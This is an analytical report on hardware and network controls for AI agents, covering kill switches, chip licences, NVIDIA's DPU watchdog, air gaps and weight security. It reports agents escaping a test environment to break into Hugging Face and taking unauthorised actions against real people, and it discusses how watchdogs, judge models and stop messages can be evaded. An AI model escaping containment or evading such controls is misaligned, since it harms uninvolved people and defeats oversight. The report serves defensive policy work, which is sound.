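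Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. A signature circuit can leak information through its power consumption, and an attacker can try to make it skip a check by disturbing its voltage. Ansari points out that smartcards and payment terminals devote considerable chip area to defences against such attacks. The criticism of the individual block is fair, but there is room to make the blocks larger. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 1,000 of them would still occupy only 0.5% of an H100. The version with 10,000 blocks would take 5%, enough to matter to a chip maker.

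Petrie chose licences over a stop signal because an owner can shield a stolen chip from any signal. A chip that needs permission to continue will stop even in a hidden building with no internet connection. But licences also make the off-switch slow. Petrie suggests that they last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable lawful customers' chips. If an agent running on a chip with two days' allowance left starts to attack a hospital, the authoriser can only refuse the next licence. Shorter licences would reduce the wait but leave customers less time to deal with an outage.

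The licence also does not depend on what the chip is calculating. Petrie leaves for future work any licences that permit only particular models or tasks.

### A stop signal that acts at once

At a conference on AI infrastructure in September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches built into the hardware (Gülen, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, 2025). According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, he wants them to work in real time. Ho noted that much of today's safety work is in software and said that the protection "has to be built into the hardware".

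Ho's call matters more for his position than for its technical content, since the reports describe his demand but no circuit that would meet it. Kill switches were only one part of the speech. Its main message, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, was that widespread AI will need computing on a global scale. But OpenAI now designs its own chips, so it could put a kill switch into a later design without waiting for another chip maker. In August 2026 Ho presented early results from Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its first custom chip for running models.

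*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, presents a possible design for a fast switch. A small module watches the data a GPU writes to memory. A trusted monitor outside the GPU decides when to intervene and sends a 64-byte message. When the message appears on the memory bus, the module checks it with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject copies of old messages. If the message is genuine, the module disables the GPU or slows it down. The operating system and the model cannot see the module, and it has no software controls they could change.

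Forzani wrote the module in RTL, a circuit description detailed enough for simulation or manufacture, and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests, the module accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched the GPU between its states as intended. This makes the thesis more concrete than the Guillotine paper, but Forzani did not test the module on a commercial accelerator.

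The module adds less than a millionth to the area of a GPU. For comparison, a millionth of the H100's transistors is 80,000, or two of Petrie's security blocks. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at a billion cycles per second. Nearly all the delay in an emergency would therefore come from the monitor's decision and the delivery of the message.

Delivering the message is the weaker part of the design. Forzani tried to hide it in ordinary sentences, encoding its bytes in the numbers a language model uses to represent the sentences' meaning. The GPU has to run a full language model to recover the bytes. A statistical test of how predictable the sentences are can pick them out, and the program that decodes them behaves differently from normal use of a model. An adversary who recognised either sign could try to block the message before it reached the memory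 bus.

A GPU with Forzani's switch keeps running if the stop message never arrives, a problem that Petrie's licences avoid. The switch suits an operator that controls its own data centre, which can deliver the message and halt the GPU within microseconds of its arrival. A government worried about stolen chips cannot count on delivering a message, so licences suit it better. Forzani's design also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted it could forge messages, including one that turns the GPU back on.

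### How far the designs have come

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related ways to govern AI computing and rated each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Embedded off-switches, FlexHEG and circuits that count an accelerator's operations were all rated "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari rated cloud companies' ability to suspend a customer's account as "currently deployable", but suspension doesn't affect chips that the customer owns.

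The ratings appeared six days before the date on Forzani's thesis. A tested circuit description is progress on one small component, but it does not resolve the hard questions about enclosures and physical attacks.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop such mechanisms and four more years for them to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years. Even if the firms had begun in April 2026, the chips would not be common before late 2031, and perhaps not until 2034. Petrie and Aarne hoped to have FlexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027, but they estimated a similar range for hardware built into the accelerator.

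Ansari also objects that a guarantee processor is a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats it controls the accelerator's limits, and a fault in it could stop legitimate work. Ansari adds that nobody has settled how much performance the accelerator would lose if all its traffic passed through such a processor. The encryption estimates above cover only part of that loss.

Petrie and Aarne's answer is redundancy. A designer could buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, give them the same instructions and compare their results. With three processors and a majority vote, a single processor that is faulty or has a hidden backdoor can't release or stop the accelerator on its own. If any disagreement stopped the accelerator instead, each extra processor would give a saboteur another way to shut it down, a risk that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. Voting also can't catch a mistake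 in the shared instructions, because all three processors would make the same mistake.

Embedded off-switches can go further, since Petrie would put blocks with different circuits and different cryptography on the same chip. But these simple blocks can only check a licence, while a guarantee processor can apply a detailed rule. The secret key that signs the licences is also a weak point, away from the chip. A thief who copied it could license every chip that accepts it, and if all copies were destroyed, those chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping several backups, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

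## The objection that a supplier's watchdog is a walled garden

Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers, so that one bad device cannot determine the outcome. Sentry comes from a single manufacturer, which also makes the accelerators, CPUs and DPUs in the reference design. This invites the objection that it is a walled garden, which covers two separate complaints. The agent can reach only approved destinations, and the customer can get the watchdog only on one supplier's hardware, under that supplier's rules and at its prices.

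### Confining the agent

Defenders of OpenShell and Sentry accept that these products confine the agent, since that is their purpose. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of agent assessments by the company's red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses). One of the four recurring failures was a lack of limits on outgoing network traffic. The others were missing access control, tools that let an agent run any code, and passwords or keys stored as readable text. The team also found that attackers routinely get past written instructions, and past a second model acting as judge, by manipulating the agent gradually or hiding an attack in a normal task such as installing a code library. A fixed list of allowed destinations is harder to get past in these ways.

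NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* applies the same idea to office work. In its first phase, each user gets a virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default, and a person has to approve any action that changes something. The second phase adds OpenShell and signed policies, which make unauthorised changes to the rules detectable.

The restriction can slow an agent down, but the operator wrote the list and can change it the same day. It would be a problem if the supplier wrote the list, for example by shipping default rules that admit its own models and leaving customers to add everyone else's. OpenShell doesn't seem to work like that. Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026) notes that OpenShell's documentation covers other companies' agents, including Claude Code and the GitHub Copilot CLI.

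### Confining the customer

The complaint about customers is harder to answer. Hardwareluxx hints at it in the headline "NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA" and notes that one company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that controls them. The article calls this "interesting" but does not criticise it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* adds that, for now, Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

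Suppose a bank installs Sentry on 1,000 servers, writes policies for it, connects its alerts to the bank's security centre and trains staff to use it. Later another company offers a cheaper accelerator. The bank can move its models but not Sentry, which needs BlueField-4. If replacing Sentry would cost $2 million and the servers have five years left, NVIDIA could charge up to $400 more per server per year than its rival before the bank would gain by leaving. The figures are invented, but with any lock-in, the cost of switching limits how much extra the supplier can charge.

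NVIDIA builds BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. This is convenient for a customer who wants those systems anyway, because the watchdog's processor is already there. It also makes it harder for other DPU makers to compete, since they would have to persuade the customer to buy a second device for a job the first can do, and then to put it on a path that NVIDIA's device already occupies.

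NVIDIA says organisations can deploy only the parts they need, and that others can extend OpenShell to platforms from companies such as Arm and Intel. According to HotHardware, OpenShell already runs on Arm processors and on x86, the type that Intel and AMD make. Its Apache licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, even in a commercial product. If NVIDIA stopped developing OpenShell or took it in an unwelcome direction, another company could continue from the last open version.

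This answer is good for OpenShell but poor for Sentry. NVIDIA argues that Sentry is needed because software on the host may fail once an agent has taken over the host. If the bank leaves, it can keep OpenShell, but NVIDIA considers that half of the platform insufficient by itself.

NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest. If an agent escaped through a bug in NVIDIA's software, the investigators' best evidence might be a log on NVIDIA's DPU, and they would be relying on NVIDIA to vouch for that DPU. Operators write their own rules, so NVIDIA does not decide what the bank's agents may do, but the bank still needs to know that the device applies those rules correctly. It can send forbidden requests to check whether Sentry blocks them, but it cannot examine code that NVIDIA has not published.

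Buying the watchdog from the company that makes the servers also has advantages. NVIDIA knows its own servers and can design them so that the DPU sits on the only path to the model. An outside company would need NVIDIA's help to do that. NVIDIA would also lose sales if its watchdog failed in public. In *Nvidia built the AI factory*, a generally favourable analysis, Kerravala (2026) says he has been urging the company to talk more about its role in security.

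### When a safety rule becomes a purchase order

At present, a customer who dislikes these terms can do without Sentry. That could change if a regulator, an insurer or a large client began to require a hardware watchdog. The people drafting the requirement would probably look at what is on the market, and might specify what Sentry offers, a separate processor that sits on the only path to the model and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. If no other product met the requirement, the safety rule would in practice require NVIDIA hardware, and customers subject to it could not use a competing accelerator, however well it worked.

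NVIDIA's sales message encourages this line of thought. Mint reports that at a briefing before the launch, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said the platform could have prevented the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, if the evaluators had been using it. An official who accepted this claim might well conclude that every evaluation needs the same equipment.

A carefully written rule would avoid the problem. It could require that a device outside the host be able to cut an agent off from its model within a stated time, and leave suppliers to show that their devices can. The time limit should depend on how quickly the danger must be stopped. A limit of five milliseconds might exclude a rival device that takes 50 milliseconds, even when the harmful action takes several minutes.

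### Shared failure

A fault in one supplier's code could also affect both the watchdog and the system it guards. Kerravala points to a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use NVIDIA's GPUs. The flaw, which security researchers at Wiz disclosed in 2025, could allow a program to escape its container. Kerravala observes that when nearly every AI workload runs on one company's code, such a flaw becomes a risk for the whole industry.

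The example shows that many customers can have the same weakness at the same time, but not that the host and the DPU share one, which an attacker would need in order to defeat Sentry. If anything, it supports the case for a second processor, because a watchdog on the DPU should survive a container escape on the host.

Separate processors can still fail together. If OpenShell and Tower used the same library to read network messages, one bug could affect both. An intruder who stole the key that NVIDIA uses to sign updates might be able to replace the software on either side. Engineers at the same company may also build the same mistaken assumption into both systems.

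Even a small overlap between the host's flaws and the DPU's can greatly raise the chance that an attacker defeats both. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance in a given year of finding a usable flaw in the host's defences, and a 2% chance of finding one in the DPU's. If the two are unrelated, the chance of finding both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If one in ten of the host's flaws also works against the DPU, the chance of defeating both becomes 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.24%, nearly six times as high. Nobody has published the real numbers for Sentry, and the overlap would be the hardest to estimate.

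Customers can reduce the overlap by adding another company's software. VentureBeat describes a combination in which a CrowdStrike product checks the agent inside the OpenShell sandbox while Cisco's AI Defense checks traffic at the edge of the network. The two products would not normally share a bug.

Other suppliers' software can also run on the DPU itself. Akamai's *Protecting AI Factories* presents a system that enforces network rules on BlueField, and Cisco's *Agent Support for NVIDIA Bluefield Networking Platform* covers a similar use. This gives customers a choice of security software, but all of it depends on the same NVIDIA platform. Cisco's software reaches the DPU through NVIDIA's development kit for DOCA, so a serious fault in DOCA or in the chip could affect both Sentry and its alternatives. Akamai says its controls are immune to weaknesses in the host, but that claim does not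 cover weaknesses in the DPU. A security system at the edge of the network, on another company's hardware, would be more independent but would see less, because it could not read the host's memory.

### What the partner list shows

NVIDIA can point to its growing number of partners as a sign that the platform is open. HotHardware noted that AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta were missing from the September 2026 partner list, and attributed their absence to competition with NVIDIA in AI chips. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Microsoft also designs AI chips and was on the list. Mint, however, reported that NVIDIA named Intel and Arm among the partners developing the platform.

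By October, according to IT-Online, NVIDIA had named OpenAI, Google and Meta as model builders whose agents businesses can run on OpenShell. It also named Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as clouds that can run the reference architecture. A bank could run an OpenAI agent in OpenShell without OpenAI changing anything in its own data centres. NVIDIA also said it was working with model builders on using OpenShell for advanced research, which would be a closer relationship, but did not name them. None of this means that OpenAI, Google or Meta has put Sentry in front of its own models.

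Other entries are similarly modest. The banks BBVA and Santander are working with NVIDIA "to explore" the architecture, and security companies such as Fortinet and Okta are integrating support for it. Neither AMD nor Intel appears in IT-Online's account of the October list, though their participation would be the best evidence that the watchdog can work on other hardware.

Lockwood gives a reason to check such lists item by item. He examined four companies' announcements about Vera BlueField-4 STX, a related NVIDIA storage system launched in May 2026 that uses Argus and Vault.

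- DDN said its products "align" with the system, but mentioned no actual integration.
- WEKA said customers could pair its products with the system, again without a specific integration.
- MinIO said it would use Vault to enforce security on S3, a common way of storing data as objects instead of files. Lockwood replies that Vault handles only files, so the two are incompatible.
- VAST described a design that passes some policy enforcement to the DPU. Lockwood considers it reasonable, and discloses that he helped create it.

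Only one of the four described a workable connection, and the judgement comes from someone with a stake in it. Sentry's partners may have done more, but the number of partners listed doesn't show that.

### Which parts a customer could take elsewhere

Sentry mixes open and proprietary parts, and several of its programs put NVIDIA's software or hardware around an open-source core. One example is DOCA Flow, which controls the network. According to WWT, a technology integrator, it uses the ordinary version of Open vSwitch, an open-source program for directing traffic, to decide where data should go. NVIDIA's hardware then moves the data.

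All these programs also depend on DOCA, which has its own terms of use. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.7.0* (2024) includes an end-user licence agreement.

| Component | What is open | What ties it to NVIDIA | What a move would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | All of it, under an Apache licence | Nothing essential | Little; it runs on x86 and Arm |
| The operator's rules | The format and the program that evaluates them, Open Policy Agent | Any rule that uses facts from Argus, such as a program's hash | Copying most rules, and finding another source for those facts |
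| DOCA Tower (messages) | Envoy, the proxy at its core | NVIDIA's additions and DOCA | Building a similar gateway on Envoy |
| DOCA Argus (host memory) | The Linux code that it has to interpret | The program itself, which needs a BlueField-3 or BlueField-4 | Writing a new memory reader for another DPU |
| DOCA Vault (files) | virtio-fs, the standard through which the host sees remote files as local | The program and DOCA | Writing a new file gateway |
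| DOCA Flow (network traffic) | The Open vSwitch controls | The hardware that carries out the decisions | Connecting the same controls to other hardware |
| BlueField-4 | Nothing that a customer could reproduce | The chip, and the attestation that depends on it | Another company's DPU, with its own attestation |

A bank could therefore keep most of its written rules but lose much of what makes them effective. A rule that says "no agent may change customer records" works with any gateway that can read the request. But NVIDIA also lets operators write rules that depend on a container's hash or on an approved list of software components, and those rules can't be enforced without something like Argus to supply the facts they depend on.

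### Whether another company's DPU could do the job

The message gateway looks like the easiest part to reproduce. Google Cloud recommends Envoy for agent traffic in general, and explains that the gateway has to identify what an agent is trying to do. Many agent protocols put the important details in the message body, which a traditional proxy forwards without inspecting. Google Cloud says Envoy's newer features address this, and they don't depend on a BlueField.

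Speed may be harder to match. Tetrate tested Envoy on a BlueField-3 in two ways. In one test, the DPU's 16 general-purpose Arm cores did all the encryption. In the other, a modified Envoy passed the encryption to dedicated circuits on the card, and Tetrate claims in its headline that this doubled throughput. Both tests used the same routes and policies, so another DPU with ordinary Arm cores could probably apply the same rules, but it would need its own encryption hardware to keep up.

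Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a design for a rival gateway, by Marvell, Red Hat and F5, that runs on a Marvell OCTEON DPU. It handles traffic in MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. The DPU decrypts each connection, checks the token that shows who is making the request, and keeps sending an agent's messages to the same server throughout a session. These functions overlap with Tower's, but none of them involves reading the host's memory. Marvell calls the blueprint open-source, but the gateway program, NGINX Plus, is a commercial product from F5, so a customer who switched would still depend on a supplier, though less than before.

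AMD and Intel also make DPUs with general-purpose Arm cores (Intel calls its version an infrastructure processing unit). Envoy and Open Policy Agent should run on them. An equivalent of Argus would take considerably more work, but it wouldn't require an NVIDIA chip. A card in a server can often read the host's memory directly if the server's settings permit it, but somebody would have to write the software that interprets the data and keep it up to date for each version of Linux.

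AWS's Nitro cards already sit between its servers and the network, so they are well placed for a watchdog. But AWS writes the software on those cards and customers cannot install their own, so only AWS could add one. A bank that chose a Nitro watchdog to avoid depending on NVIDIA would therefore depend on AWS instead. Reading memory would also be awkward, because AWS sells Nitro partly on the promise that nobody at AWS can read a customer's memory.

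### What would settle the charge

A first step would be to publish an interface that specifies how a watchdog identifies the agent that sent a request, how it receives rules, how an operator orders a quarantine and what a signed report contains. Some of this must already exist, because IT-Online reports that ServiceNow's AI Passport can send policies to both OpenShell and Sentry. That lets ServiceNow give instructions to NVIDIA's watchdog. The harder test is whether AMD or Marvell could build a different watchdog that accepts the same instructions.

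A specification alone would not prove that other companies could implement Sentry, since it can leave out details that only its author knows. For this reason, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has long asked for two independent implementations that work together before a specification reaches its highest level. Sentry's second implementation would have to run on another company's DPU and pass the same trials. An independent laboratory could give both devices the same rules, let an agent break out of its sandbox, and compare what each device detected, what it blocked and how long it took.

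The bank could then repeat the trial with its own policies and measure the cost of moving. If moving cost $50,000 instead of $2 million, the most NVIDIA could add to its price would fall from $400 to $10 per server per year.

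## The case for an air gap and what disconnection costs

An operator that disconnects its agents avoids much of the argument over suppliers, because any company's accelerators can run behind an air gap. The operator also doesn't have to decide which outside addresses an agent may contact. But some agents can't do their jobs offline, and keeping a site disconnected takes more staff and procedure than one might expect.

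### Why advocates prefer no connection to a guarded one

A watchdog must allow or block every request that passes through it, and a persistent agent can make many. Suppose a watchdog blocks 99.9% of attempts to reach a forbidden system, and an agent tries 1,000 different ways. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Behind an air gap, the number of attempts doesn't matter because none of them has a route out.

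The example understates the protection from a watchdog that quarantines the agent as well as blocking its attempts. If the watchdog cuts the agent off at the first attempt it detects, the agent succeeds only if its first attempt goes undetected, which has a 0.1% chance. But agents also run into refusals during ordinary work, so quarantining them after every refusal would interrupt many harmless tasks.

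Air gaps gained support in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alspach (2026) interviewed three security executives for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, an article in the trade publication CRN. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said a sandbox was no longer enough: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." He expects agents to look for weaknesses that let them move from one layer of containment to the next until they reach their objective.

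Andrew Scott, a security chief at the vendor Todyl, said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation. He sees it as part of the responsibility of building models with advanced hacking skills, since a test that goes wrong can harm people who weren't involved. Chris Konrad of WWT agreed that the industry needs a safe place to test such models, but he described his own company's test centre and did not call for an air gap.

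All three work for companies that sell security products or services, and they offered opinions rather than measurements. Sidhu's reasoning is still sound for the danger he describes, which is an agent crossing from one network to another. Alspach applies it to models with the most powerful cyber capabilities, for which ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough.

### From classified networks to factories

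Defence and intelligence agencies have long kept systems at different security levels apart, but their staff still need to move data between them. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* notes that the agencies have used "cross-domain" technology to do this for many years. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the guidance, wants to make the technology easier for others to adopt.

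Industry has a similar history. Operational technology (OT) is the computing that controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), engineers traditionally designed these systems to run disconnected from external networks. Companies later connected them to business networks and cloud services to save money and respond faster. The official guidance *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* gives the same account and adds that outside vendors now have connections too.

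Current advice for industry accepts that many of these links will stay. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries, tells owners to prepare a business case for each connection, covering its purpose, what could happen if someone compromised it, and which senior person is responsible for the risk. It also tells them to switch links on only when needed and to have a plan for isolating the system in an emergency.

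The history suggests that air gaps tend to erode, because each new connection is useful to somebody. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside an industrial network may be missing from the network diagram, so an operator could think the network is still air-gapped when it is not.

### How a well-run air gap works

For the building, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest level of AI security, adapts US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. All equipment must be wired, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and people must enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Staffing a site around the clock with two people takes 336 person-hours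 a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness.

Data usually enters and leaves an air-gapped system on removable media. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) advises organisations to buy their own drives, label each one to show where it belongs, and treat all other drives as untrusted. Only named staff should use the organisation's drives, and only for approved purposes. They should scan a drive before and after use, reformat it before moving it to a different environment, and write-protect it if the receiving machine only needs to read the files. They can also compare each file's hash before and after the transfer.

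Some sites use a one-way link, known as a data diode or unidirectional gateway, instead of carrying every file by hand. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no path back. The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it has to send extra copies or add codes that let the receiver repair errors. A diode is still a network connection, so a site that uses one does not have an air gap in the strict sense.

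The direction of the link determines what it protects. An outward diode lets a power station report its readings while preventing anyone outside from sending commands back. But it would also let an AI agent send messages out, and a single message could do harm if an outside machine acted on it. An inward diode is safer for containing an agent because it can deliver updates but carry nothing out, though the operator then needs another way to retrieve the results.

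Inspecting incoming data is the hardest part. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area while software screens it for attacks, including text written to manipulate an AI model. Anything suspicious would be isolated for people to review. They concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An air gap still requires judging what is harmful, but it reduces the amount of data to judge and gives reviewers hours or days, whereas an inline watchdog may have milliseconds.

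### Stuxnet and the limits of the practice

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack designed to reach isolated machines. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the attackers wanted to reprogram the controllers in a specific industrial system, probably in Iran, and hide the changes from its staff. Engineers often program such controllers from Windows computers that have no internet connection. Stuxnet could copy itself onto removable drives, which Symantec thinks it probably used for the last step to those computers.

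Symantec describes its account of the Stuxnet attack as speculation based on the program's technical features. The evidence for how Stuxnet spread is stronger, because each copy recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody had apparently put the same infected USB stick into three computers.

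Scanning the drives might not have been enough. The earliest copy in Symantec's analysis dates from June 2009, a year before the security company VirusBlokAda reported the program. Symantec's software flagged it only as a generic "Trojan Horse" until July 2010, when the company added a specific detection. The attackers had also used stolen certificates to give some versions valid digital signatures. Symantec considers it possible that a contractor brought the program in, in which case a ban on outside drives might have worked better.

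Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) argues that people who responded to Stuxnet by stressing air gaps, antivirus software and security patches had failed to understand the attack. This is a fair warning against relying on an air gap alone, but the gap did make the attackers' work harder. They could not expect to control the program once it reached its target, so they had to build in every function needed for the sabotage. Symantec estimates that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months.

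An isolated AI agent would not have the same difficulty, because its model is already inside the air gap and can study its surroundings and change its plan without outside instructions. The main danger is also in what leaves the air gap rather than what enters it, since an agent under test might put a harmful program on the drive used to export its results. Because the program would be new, a scanner that looks for known malware could easily miss it.

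Research has also shown that data can leak from isolated computers through physical emissions. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists this leakage among the possible routes of attack.

### Security levels for a model's weights

The most developed plans for isolating AI systems are meant to stop theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five levels of protection. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

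| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, with encryption for every transfer |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights, and software that lets staff use them without copying them |
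| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. The experts disagreed about the upper levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others believing no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

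SL5 also makes an exception for "production use", which includes answering customers' requests over the internet. This is a major weakness, because a thief who cannot reach the isolated copy of the weights can try to steal the connected one. RAND recommends developing specialised security hardware for models in production use.

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. Its best model would be worth more for internal work than for serving customers, so the company would have less reason to connect the model to the internet.

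The design has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one surrounds the "SL5 Network", which has no external connections. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the most valuable models and run only software that staff have tested and signed. Hardware restricts how quickly data can leave an enclave, so that the weights would take too long to steal even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The cap works because weights are far larger than most of the results people need. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure, but the arithmetic is simple. Take a model of two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a cap of one million bits per second:

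- Copying all the weights would take 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.
- At six bytes per word, the same link could carry about 20,000 words of English every second.
- A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need about 46 days, if nobody else used the link.

Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such caps extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others said they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

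A cap can't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the know-how behind AI models can be passed on in a brief conversation. A short harmful program would also cross the link in well under a second. The draft standard does not yet include measures specifically for a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), although Thiergart and colleagues say many defences against states would also help against one.

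Parts of the design also depart from a strict air gap. The enclaves have a limited connection to the rest of the SL5 Network, which can join several sites through encrypted lines. Each line would have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this could protect long-distance links from a hostile state.

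### Moving an AI test inside

Testing a dangerous agent requires less elaborate protection than SL5, but the operator still has to bring everything the agent needs inside the gap. Consider a laboratory that wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. A careful version of the test might go as follows:

1. Staff set up accelerators, hosts and storage on an internal network with no outside connection. They remove or disable all wireless hardware.

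2. They bring in the encrypted weights on the laboratory's own drives and check the hashes on arrival.

3. They install the agent's software, along with the programming tools, manuals and code libraries it is likely to need. If the agent asks for a library they forgot, somebody has to screen it and carry it in.

4. They build the targets, which might be copies of mail servers, databases and office computers filled with invented data. A realistic network may also need simulated employees who log in and open messages.

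5. They run the test and watch it from inside the site.

6. They take out only the scores and records that reviewers need, preferably as plain text on a new drive. Reviewers should be careful about giving these records to another AI system, which might follow instructions that the agent had written in them.

7. They erase the test machines and rebuild them, so that nothing the agent left behind affects the next test.

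Steps 3 and 4 are likely to take most of the work. The weights are a known set of files, but nobody can know in advance everything a capable agent will try to use.

### What disconnected agents cannot do

An agent can't work behind an air gap if its job is to book flights, buy supplies, search the web or answer customers' emails, or if its model runs in another company's data centre. Disconnecting such an agent has the same effect as quarantining it.

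A local model solves the second problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, though it may be less capable than the best models available online. Suppliers can also install closed models at isolated sites. In 2024, Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. Such a system can read and summarise documents on the isolated network, but it can't check them against today's news.

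The coding agent from the earlier sections is a more promising candidate for an air gap. It needs the program, the tests and code libraries, all of which the company could keep on an internal network. Requiring a business case for each connection, as the NCSC does for industrial systems, would help a company find out which of its agents need the internet.

Maintenance also slows. Security fixes must pass the same screening as other data, so machines inside may keep known flaws longer, and an agent inside could exploit them. At SL5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the system running, so staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault.

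Disconnection might hinder large training runs most. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each Weight Enclave to one site and forbid direct network connections between enclaves, so a developer training one model at two sites would have to carry large updates between them on encrypted drives. They speculate that the sites could exchange updates daily, but accept that this kind of training may prove infeasible. If the sites would otherwise exchange updates every ten seconds, one daily delivery would replace 8,640 exchanges.

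Research would change too. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside the enclaves, where researchers would have to test and sign every program before running it. People and AI models could experiment more freely in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

### What a closed test can miss

Testing behind an air gap can also underestimate what a model would do for a real attacker if the test blocks every difficult route in advance, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site that discusses an analysis by Ava Callegari. For example, an agent might break into a company by finding a password that an employee had accidentally published online. In a closed test without that page, the agent fails, and the evaluators may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

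In one evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Diario TI stresses that these agents did not escape, though some then took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Making a test more realistic can put people at risk who never agreed to take part.

Diario TI recommends opening the test in stages. Evaluators would begin with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to a monitored environment with approved destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that changes something. Testing responsibly in this way would make research slower and more expensive.

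A laboratory could also estimate how much its closed test underestimates a model's abilities by giving an older, weaker model the same tasks with and without internet access. If the older model solved 40% of the tasks online and 30% offline, the offline result would probably be too low for a newer model as well. The difference might be larger for the newer model, because it could make better use of what it found online.

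### Where air gaps and watchdogs combine

The table compares a strict air gap with a watchdog on a DPU, such as Sentry.

| | Air gap | Watchdog on a DPU |
|---|---|---|
| Threats stopped | Remote intruders, an agent's access to outside systems, and theft of the weights over the internet | Forbidden requests that the watchdog recognises, including those from an agent that has taken over its host |
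| Work still possible | Any task whose model, tools and data fit inside | Most online work that the operator's rules allow |
| Parties to trust | The staff who enter the site, carry the drives and inspect the data | The DPU's supplier and the people who write the rules |
| Typical failure | An infected drive, a forgotten wireless link, or a connection that somebody added for convenience | A harmful request that looks harmless, a rule that allows too much, or a flaw in the DPU |

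An air gap and a watchdog can cover some of each other's weaknesses. NIST notes that guarding the boundaries between parts of a network doesn't stop an intruder from moving around within one part. Similarly, an air gap doesn't stop an agent inside it from attacking the machine that stores its test scores. A watchdog inside the gap could block the agent's request to that machine, cut the agent off from its model and keep a record beyond the agent's reach.

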